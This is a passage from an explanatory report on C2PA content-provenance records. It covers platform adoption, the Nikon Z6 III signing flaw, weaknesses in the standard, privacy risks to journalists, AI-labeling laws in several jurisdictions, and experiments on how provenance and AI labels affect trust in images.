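Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use the data in origin records internally without showing it to users. He expected more of them to display it in the following months. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said more bluntly in 2026 that platforms had the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. The audits mostly support Quinn, since LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI, which shows that the task is possible.

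### A camera that signed a fake

In early September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, found a way to make Nikon's Z6 III sign a picture it hadn't taken. The camera can combine a new exposure with an image already on its memory card, and it signed the result even when the stored image came from elsewhere. He used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

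Horshack's method was more serious than photographing a fake on a screen. Sony's system records depth information, which can reveal that a camera was pointed at a flat surface, but Horshack put an exact digital copy of the fake into the camera, so there was no screen to detect.

Nikon suspended its signing service, but this only stopped more users from installing certificates. It then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate does no good if the software that verifies images never checks whether certificates have been revoked.

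Many checking tools did not tell users that Nikon had revoked a camera's certificate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked it in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still labeled the signature on an AI image valid, while a second tool, Verifieddit, labeled it invalid. C2PA's conformance program had approved both tools, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

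Revocation also hurts honest photographers, because their pictures become suspect along with the fakes. A reliable time stamp would help them by showing which pictures existed before anyone knew about the flaw.

### Weak points in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues are from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency (NSA). They examined version 2.2 of the standard, several checking tools and the conformance program. They also wrote out the steps of signing and checking as logic and searched for ways an attacker could interfere, an approach known as formal methods.

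The Nikon problem is a general one, because the standard doesn't require tools to check for revoked certificates. If someone stole the BBC's key, some tools might keep accepting forgeries in the BBC's name even after it revoked its certificate.

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to query a server about a particular certificate, which can reveal who is looking at what. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that tools download a list of all revoked certificates instead, a method the standard forbids. Their proposal looks better for both security and privacy, because the tool would detect the Nikon forgery and the server could see only that someone had downloaded the list.

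Someone can also replace a record's time stamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp. Replacing a 2020 stamp with a new one would erase the evidence that the footage was old. The researchers suggest putting a stamped date inside the signed part of the record.

The standard also lets a camera leave part of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro does this with the location, so that photographers can remove it later for safety. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and an approved tool displayed the false one without a warning. A false location could support a false caption, and the valid signature would make the caption more convincing. The researchers propose additional signatures, so that a photographer could still remove the location but nobody could replace it unnoticed.

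Records can also expire. An image from a pilot program at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporates some of the team's suggestions, as does the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns. The researchers call C2PA a promising idea but conclude that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The NSA had sounded more positive in January 2025, when it and partner agencies published guidance describing C2PA's Content Credentials as a way to show where media come from.

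The warning is right for anyone who would accept a valid record as proof, but it seems too strict for a newsroom that treats the record as one piece of evidence among several. None of the four examples in the study's summary involves changing what a signed picture shows without breaking its signature. The forged pug picture required a faulty camera, and the other examples concern dates, locations and expired certificates, which a reporter can often check in other ways.

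A valid record can also contradict a watermark in the same file. Nemecek and colleagues took watermarked AI images and signed them with a record that mentioned only editing, which the standard permits. The record and the watermark each passed their own check. A joint check they propose, which compares the two, sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, but every image came from one generator and the tests used only one kind of watermark.

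### Risks to people who film abuses

A reliable record can endanger the person who made it. WITNESS supports provenance technology, but its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes several ways that records could expose journalists and human rights workers. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report at length.

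In one hypothetical scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that adds the user's account details to every file. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu the filmmaker has never opened. The filmmaker records a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains the filmmaker's name.

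Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide who filmed the footage. Suppose a human rights group publishes most of its work under its own name but removes the name from footage of a conflict zone. Both sets of files still show which software signed them. If few people in the region use that software, a government could work out who filmed it.

Viewers may leave traces too, because some tools contact an outside server when they check a record, and the server can log the viewer's network address, approximate location and the time. WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing signed work, without any change to the standard.

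These scenarios are not documented cases, but they rely on features that already exist. Katz replies that most assertions are optional, that users can redact sensitive ones, and that certificates can use pseudonyms. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, goes further and describes methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One aim is to let photographers prove that they work for an agency such as Reuters without revealing, even to the agency, which of them signed a picture, so that the agency can't be forced to identify the signer.

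Such methods would answer the objection about names fairly well. They help less when software has few users, because the record reveals the group even if it identifies no individual. They also don't help people who never learn that their software is adding personal details. The simplest protection is to leave identity out unless users choose to add it, and to show them what a file contains before they export it.

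### Doubt cast on people without the right device

Katz expects that "bare content will stand out" as signing spreads, and that people will then have less reason to strip records. But content from a witness whose phone is too old to sign it would also look suspicious.

C2PA recognized this danger in its assessment of possible harms. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists the risk of worsening existing inequalities in whose accounts people hear and trust. An earlier version mentions marginalized communities and smaller media outlets that lack the tools or can't use them consistently, sometimes for privacy reasons.

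Signing could plausibly become a standard feature of phones in the long run, so that nobody would need an expensive camera, but this depends heavily on Apple. Katz wrote in August 2026 that Apple hadn't committed to the standard. By October the company was engaging with content authenticity efforts, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026). Even if every new phone signed its pictures, older ones would remain in use for years, especially in poorer countries.

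A better reply is to limit what people may conclude from a missing record. Katz suggests that courts should count it against a picture only when there is reason to expect one. A company that submits a recording from its own new, signing cameras should have to explain why the record is missing, but a bystander with a five-year-old phone should not. Newsrooms could adopt the same rule, but it would be much harder to build into an icon on a social media feed.

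### Europe's rules for AI companies

Both audits tested voluntary promises. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with some exceptions. Regulators can fine violators up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

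An EU code of practice accompanies these rules, and WITNESS took part in the process that produced it, according to Techdirt. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to use C2PA by name, but Katz expects many of them to choose it because it is already the most widely supported standard.

Article 50 doesn't require social media platforms to preserve or display the marks, so a platform could discard a record during upload even if the generator had complied fully. Further amendments to the AI Act took effect on December 2, 2026, including a ban on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. WITNESS warned two days later that enforcement remains a challenge.

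### California's rules for platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act covers more of the journey from camera to viewer. The legislature passed it in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to platforms and device makers. Its duties arrive in stages:

- Since August 2, 2026, companies behind AI generators have had to embed a disclosure in their output and give the public a free tool for checking it.
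- From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect records that follow recognized standards, tell users whether content is AI-generated or altered, and let them inspect the record. They also may not strip such records from files.
- From January 1, 2028, makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders must have their devices write records by default, though users may be able to turn this off.

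The original act applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately, removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act now covers any company whose generator is open to the public in California. This closes a gap, since a forger could have used a smaller service. The act still can't do much about someone who runs a modified model on a private computer.

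In August, legislators were considering another bill, AB 2713, which would rework the platform rules and protect records when users download a file, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*). A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, very little for a company the size of Meta. How much the law deters large platforms will therefore depend on what courts count as one violation.

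The platform duties address the failures Indicator found more directly than Article 50 does. Instagram, for example, would have to start reading the records that OpenAI and Google already write. But a duty to display records also makes a forged one more valuable. If platforms don't check for revoked certificates, they could tell millions of people that a fake came from a real camera. According to SB 1000's findings, "AI provenance technology is still developing".

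### China and India

China's labeling rules took effect in September 2025. Generators must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If it is missing, a platform must still add a warning when the uploader says the content is synthetic or the platform's own checks suggest it is. Katz notes that China hasn't placed similar duties on device makers.

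India brought in its rules in February 2026. Large platforms there must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic posts. Some advertisements now need AI labels in both countries, as well as in the EU and New York, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

These rules can cover fakes that have no origin record, which California's platform duties can't. But they rely on detection, and false alarms can discredit real recordings.

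### Early signs of compliance

There is little evidence yet on whether the new laws work. Indicator's second audit came months before the EU and California rules began, and platforms have until January to comply with California's. Some companies have started to act. Techdirt reports that Anthropic began watermarking its AI models' text because of the EU rules. Katz says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all indicated they will adopt C2PA. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

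Committee membership is weak evidence, since Meta was already a member when Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. A better test would be to repeat Indicator's audit in early 2027 with the same generators and platforms, adding photographs from cameras that sign them. Regulators would then know which company to question if LinkedIn still missed Meta AI's images or Instagram still ignored OpenAI's records.

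## Do these measures restore trust in content?

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to let users inspect a file's origin record, but people who see a record may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Experiments can test this well because researchers know which items are false and randomly choose who sees a label. Results so far are mixed, partly because studies measure different kinds of trust.

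### Four things that "restoring trust" can mean

A measure might lead people to believe fewer fakes or more real recordings. It might improve their discernment, the difference between how much they believe real items and how much they believe fake ones. It might also raise their trust in a particular source or in the media in general.

Suppose people believe 70 percent of real recordings and 40 percent of fakes, so their discernment is 30 points. A campaign then warns that AI fakes are everywhere, and belief in both falls by 10 points. A study that tested only fakes would report a success. But discernment is still 30 points, because people have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

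The table below illustrates this with the earlier feed of 1,000 recordings, 50 of them synthetic. The last column counts the real recordings people doubt plus the fakes they believe.

| | Belief in real items | Belief in fakes | Discernment | Mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 305 |
| After a general warning | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 395 |
| After labels that reduce only belief in fakes | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 300 |
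| After proof that raises only belief in real items | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 210 |

The general warning adds 90 mistakes. Labels on fakes and proof for real recordings improve discernment equally, but the labels prevent 5 mistakes and the proof prevents 95, because real recordings outnumber fakes by 19 to 1. But some mistakes are much worse than others. Believing one fake picture of a broken railway bridge can do more harm than doubting many ordinary videos.

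These numbers are invented, but people do seem to err on the side of doubt. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. That strengthens the case for measures that help people recognize real recordings.

Trust in a source is harder to judge, because more trust is good only if the source deserves it. A label that led people to trust a propaganda site as much as an honest newspaper could raise average trust while leaving readers worse off.

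### What origin records do to trust

The largest of these experiments found that origin records increase trust in news outlets (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*). In it, 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway each saw six previews of news articles, three from an outlet that the public tends to trust and three from one that it trusts less. In the UK, these were BBC News and The Sun.

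Some previews had no label. Others had the Content Credentials logo alone, or the logo with details such as the picture's source, date and location. The fullest version also described the edits to the picture and explained how the outlet had verified it. The table shows the changes relative to no label, on seven-point scales.

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
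|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date and location | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The full label raised average trust in the outlets from 3.91 without a label to about 4.4. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones. The logo alone made no difference to trust in the American outlets.

The experiment by Trattner and colleagues can't show whether labels help people tell deceptive images from authentic ones, because it included no deceptive images. They used only stock and editorial photographs and deliberately excluded AI-generated ones. They also had to make up some label details that weren't public, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits throughout. Participants' trust still rose, so a forger's label with plausible details would presumably have raised it too. This is why the controls on who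 can get a certificate matter so much.

The order of the questions may have made the effect larger. Before rating each outlet, participants had to say whether it was clear who had made its pictures, when they were made, and whether anyone had verified them. People who saw no label would have noticed how little they knew, and might have rated the outlet lower as a result.

A smaller study by an overlapping team, *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect on trust in images. In the study, 202 people in the US and UK chose articles on a mock news site. Some saw a C2PA label under the pictures, and others saw a new label that graded the quality of the record with a letter, like a nutrition score. Average trust in the images was 4.81 out of 7 without labels and 4.93 with the C2PA label. This result is compatible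 with the 0.09-point effect in the larger experiment, because each group had only about 50 people and the study could easily have missed an effect that small.

All the labels did increase trust in the *articles*, probably because many participants misunderstood what the labels covered. When Forstner and colleagues asked what the label meant, 44 percent of participants included "how trustworthy the article is" in their answers, although it described only the picture. Between 2 and 6 percent clicked for an explanation. A partisan site could exploit this confusion by putting a properly signed photograph on a false story.

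An older experiment did include deceptive images. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate nine images and videos in a mock Twitter feed, first without and then with records of their origin. Two items were deceptive composites of material from different sources, and two others were not composites but came with false claims.

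The records worked well against the composites. People's trust fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale when the records showed that someone had combined several sources. Intact records did little for honest items. Trust in honest items didn't change significantly when every record in the feed was intact, and it rose by 0.19 points when some of the other records were visibly faulty.

Faulty records reduced trust much more. Trust in an honest item fell by 0.53 points when its record was incomplete and by 1.14 when the record was invalid. Each figure comes from a single news article, so the exact sizes mean little. However, other participants who saw the same articles with intact records reacted far less negatively, so the faulty records were probably the cause. The finding is also more credible because three of the five researchers worked for the BBC or Adobe, which both helped found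 C2PA.

Some suspicion of an invalid record is reasonable, but records also fail for innocent reasons, such as when the one from Arizona's Secretary of State expired. If platforms display records before the technology is reliable, they could reduce trust in many genuine pictures. A plain explanation, such as "this record has expired", would probably do less harm than the word "invalid", which some participants said they didn't understand.

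### Notes, fact-checks and AI labels on the same fakes

Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) directly compared three kinds of correction in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*. They used Grok to generate ten pictures and gave each a false caption. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, including a picture of the Frisian Islands under water. The other five were hostile to immigration, including a picture of refugees putting up tents in a public park.

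Each of the 1,018 Dutch adults in the study saw one picture. Some saw it without a label, while others saw a label that appeared to come from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users. The user label imitated X's Community Notes, with the heading "Readers added context". Apart from the source, all three labels had the same message, that the photo was made with AI and the claim was misleading. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

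| | No label | AI label | Fact-check | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the image | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Belief in the false claim | 3.07 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.69 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But every label moved both averages in the right direction, and the community note reduced belief in the claim by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A study of this size could easily miss an effect that small, so the result doesn't show that labels do nothing.

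The note did significantly reduce belief in the false claims for the immigration pictures, where belief was 3.31 without a label and 2.56 with a note (d = 0.37, about a third of a standard deviation). It had no significant effect for climate change. The immigration result comes from only about 130 people per group, and Weikmann and colleagues tested many combinations of label, topic and attitude, so someone should repeat it before platforms rely on it.

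Results for the same pictures give some support to the argument that people who distrust experts will more readily accept a correction from other users. The note reduced the credibility of the immigration images most among people who had little trust in fact-checkers. It also worked better on people with stronger anti-immigration views, who had initially found the images more credible. But a 2024 study by Martel and Rand, cited by Weikmann and colleagues, found that warnings from fact-checkers work even on people who distrust them. Notes may therefore have less of an advantage with this group than their supporters hope.

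The content of a correction may matter more than who wrote it. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) compared community notes with plain flags that mark a post as misleading, and found that notes increased trust in fact-checking. Weikmann and colleagues think the notes probably did so because they explained what was wrong. Their own experiment gave all three labels the same short explanation, which would have removed that advantage. If they are right, fact-checkers could gain much of the benefit of notes by giving a short explanation instead of the one-word verdict Meta used to show.

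The Dutch experiment used only fake pictures, so it could test whether corrections reduce belief in fakes, but not whether seeing corrections also makes people doubt real photographs. The experiment by Trattner and colleagues has the opposite limitation.

### What labels do to the images without them

Once people know that a platform labels AI images, they may assume that an image without a label is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested for it among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and said whether the event in each had happened. One group saw no labels. The other groups saw either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label on three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person.

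Both labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no detectable difference. Perceived authenticity rose by 0.019 for images without labels, about a fifth of the size of the drop for labeled ones.

This increase is less harmful than it sounds, because six of the nine unlabeled images were real news photographs and only three were AI pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues analyzed the two kinds separately. Authenticity ratings rose by 0.024 for the real photographs, which is an improvement, and by 0.011 for the unlabeled AI pictures, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to show whether the effect differs between the two.

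Even a small rise could matter if a platform labels few of its fakes. Assume that the effects stay constant however many fakes have labels:

> average change in belief in fakes = 0.019 × share unlabeled − 0.09 × share labeled

If the platform labels half of its fakes, average belief in them falls by about 0.036. If it labels 10 percent, average belief rises by about 0.008. Average belief is unchanged at about 17 percent, so labeling a smaller share leaves the fakes more believed, on average, than labeling none.

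The one-in-six figure uses the combined increase for all unlabeled images. The smaller estimate for unlabeled AI images puts the break-even point at about one fake in nine. Instagram's rate in Indicator's second audit, about one in seven, lies between the two.

Discernment would still improve in this illustration, because real photographs also gain credibility. The effects probably also depend on how common labels are. Participants saw them on a quarter of the posts, and people who rarely see a label may read less into its absence. The calculation is better read as a reason to label as many fakes as possible than as an argument against labels.

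Labeling real content might also help. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without one. This effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some headlines as "Verified", presumably because people no longer took the absence of a warning as a sign of approval. A valid camera record could do the same for pictures, though it would also make people more suspicious of real pictures without one.

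### When "AI-generated" sounds like "false"

An AI label describes how an image was made, but people may take it as a judgment of whether the caption is true. To test this, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. The posts covered all four combinations of real or AI-generated images with true or false claims. The researchers created the posts with AI images and true claims by taking AI images from false posts and rewriting the captions.

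One group saw no labels and another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, a third of the posts were wrong about their images, either because an AI image had no label or because a real photograph had one. Taking the two groups with labels together, these were the effects:

| Post | Effect of labels on people's judgment of the claim |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More accurate |
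| AI image, true claim | Less accurate |
| Real photograph, false claim | Less accurate |
| Real photograph, true claim | No significant change |

People seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating claims with labeled images as false and those with unlabeled images as true. When this shortcut gave the right answer, it helped only a little. People correctly judged 84.9 percent of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled and 82.1 percent when they weren't.

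The researchers measured discernment with a standard formula from psychology:

> d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who believed true and false claims equally often would score zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made discernment slightly worse. A person with average scores and average caution would believe about 41 percent of the true claims and 24 percent of the false ones without labels, and about 40 and 25 percent with them. The difference in scores was barely statistically significant (p = .046), so the safer conclusion is that the labels failed to improve discernment.

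The harm to judgments about real photographs is more serious, because false captions on real images are so common. For example, the lack of an AI label could make the false caption on the old Spanish train video more convincing.

This side effect may not be general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi that found no increase in belief in unlabeled news headlines. Images may work differently from text. The German study of Instagram users provides little evidence on this point, because all of its real photographs showed real events.

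Labels were popular despite their weak effects. About 76 percent of the people who had seen them wanted them on real platforms. But many didn't trust them to be complete. In the group where every label was correct, 67 percent said they had noticed AI images without labels, though every AI image was labeled. The question may have prompted this answer, but the result also suggests that even a perfect system would have trouble convincing people that it had caught everything.

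### Real photographs taken for fakes

Readers can also be suspicious of real photographs in respectable publications. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 UK adults read the same article from The Conversation, a news site where academics write the articles. The article was about protests in California and came with either a real news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Participants then had to say whether the image was AI-generated.

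| Image | Share who called it AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with the agency's credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labeled as AI | 51.6% |

People called the uncredited photograph AI-generated about as often as the unlabeled AI image, so as a group they couldn't tell the two apart. The credit line made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. Even when the caption labeled the image as AI-generated, nearly half said it wasn't.

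These figures probably overstate how many people doubted the photograph while reading. Readers had to answer yes or no even if they weren't sure, and those guessing at random would have called it AI-generated about half the time. The question may also have made readers suspicious, since many seem not to have thought about the image's origin until the researchers asked.

The type of image had no average effect on whether readers asked for the site's newsletter, with the share who did ranging from 36.5 to 39.3 percent across groups. But people who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and thought less of the site, even when the photograph was real.

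Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the image drive behavior. This is plausible, but readers weren't randomly assigned their beliefs, and someone who already disliked the site might have been more likely to call its photograph fake. The researchers tried to address this by using the randomly assigned labels to estimate the effect of beliefs. They found evidence of an effect on how people rated the site, but their estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show one. The AI label might also have lowered ratings directly, for instance by suggesting that the site was cutting costs.

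The results suggest that a small credit line isn't enough to protect a newsroom's real photographs from suspicion. Trattner and colleagues found the largest gains with a prominent panel of details, but they did not ask whether people thought the pictures were AI-generated. Combining the two designs would show whether a full origin record leads fewer people to mistake a real photograph for a fake.

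### Experiments on the liar's dividend

False denials take advantage of this suspicion. In 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published the best-known experiments on the liar's dividend in the *American Political Science Review*. Across five surveys, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read a response the researchers had written for the politician. Some of the responses falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

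The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They were largely ineffective when people had seen it on video. They didn't reduce general trust in the media.

The video result is reassuring, and it fits Rini's view that recordings have an authority that testimony lacks. But the experiments predate video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. If Rini is right that convincing fakes weaken that authority, the same denials should work better against video now. Repeating the video experiment would test that prediction.

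In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement claiming that footage of him and another man, Nour Al-Daem Taha, was AI-generated. He argued that recordings of their voices were publicly available and that AI had advanced enough to imitate them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that people who responded largely distrusted this claim. Many cited Ardol's reputation or called for accountability, and about one in twenty thought he wasn't important enough to fake.

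This was not an experiment, and people who respond to a politician's post may not be typical of the public. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* also reports more uncertainty about Ardol's claim than about an actual deepfake used for comparison. Uncertainty may be enough to help a politician who lies, because supporters who think the truth is unknowable can keep supporting the politician.

The seven label and record experiments in this section can't show whether verification reduces the liar's dividend, because none of them included a denial. In a direct test, researchers would show people a real recording of a politician's misconduct, followed by the politician's claim that it was fake. Some people would then see nothing more, while others would see a fact-check, a community note, a valid camera record or a second video from another angle. The researchers would measure both belief in the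 recording and support for the politician, since people may accept that a video is real and still forgive what it shows.

The test would also need some fake recordings with truthful denials. Otherwise, a measure that made people believe every recording would look like a success. Comparing a camera record with a second video would be especially useful, because supporters of witness networks expect independent recordings to persuade people more than any single file. None of these seven experiments tested that.

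### Trust over months and years

The seven experiments differ in which kinds of trust they could measure.

| Experiment | Belief in deceptive items | Belief in real items | Trust in a source | Change in trust in the media at large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trattner and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forstner and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
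| Weikmann and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adena and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only three of the studies included both deceptive and real items, which a test of discernment requires. Two of those three tested AI labels, and the third tested an early version of origin records on just nine items. None showed community notes on a mixture of true and false posts, although users of X see that mixture every day.

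The last column has no positive answers, partly because each experiment took place in a single session. Typical completion times, available for six of them, ranged from 7 to 15 minutes. General trust in the media is unlikely to change much in that time. Trattner and colleagues asked how much people trusted their country's news media, but only before showing them the labels.

Longer use could strengthen or weaken the effects, because people might learn what the labels mean or stop noticing them. A few well-publicized errors could also damage trust in the labels. Most participants who saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues expected users to lose trust if they discovered labeling errors, even rare ones.

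Field experiments can capture some of this. In a 2025 experiment cited by Adena and colleagues, Campante and colleagues found that drawing readers' attention to AI-generated misinformation can increase their use of a major news outlet, probably because people who worry more about fakes value a source they trust more highly. General trust in online content and trust in a particular newspaper could therefore move in opposite directions, and a study that measured only one would be misleading.

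A platform could run a longer trial by showing origin records or notes to a random half of its users for six months. Researchers would survey both halves before and after about their trust in particular outlets and in the media generally. They would also show both halves new, unlabelled posts, some real, some synthetic and some miscaptioned. That would show whether people had become better judges themselves or had only learned to follow the labels. Users in the two halves would still talk to one another and share posts, which would make the effects look smaller than they are. Assigning whole regions instead of individual users would reduce that problem, but the trial would then need many regions to give a precise answer.
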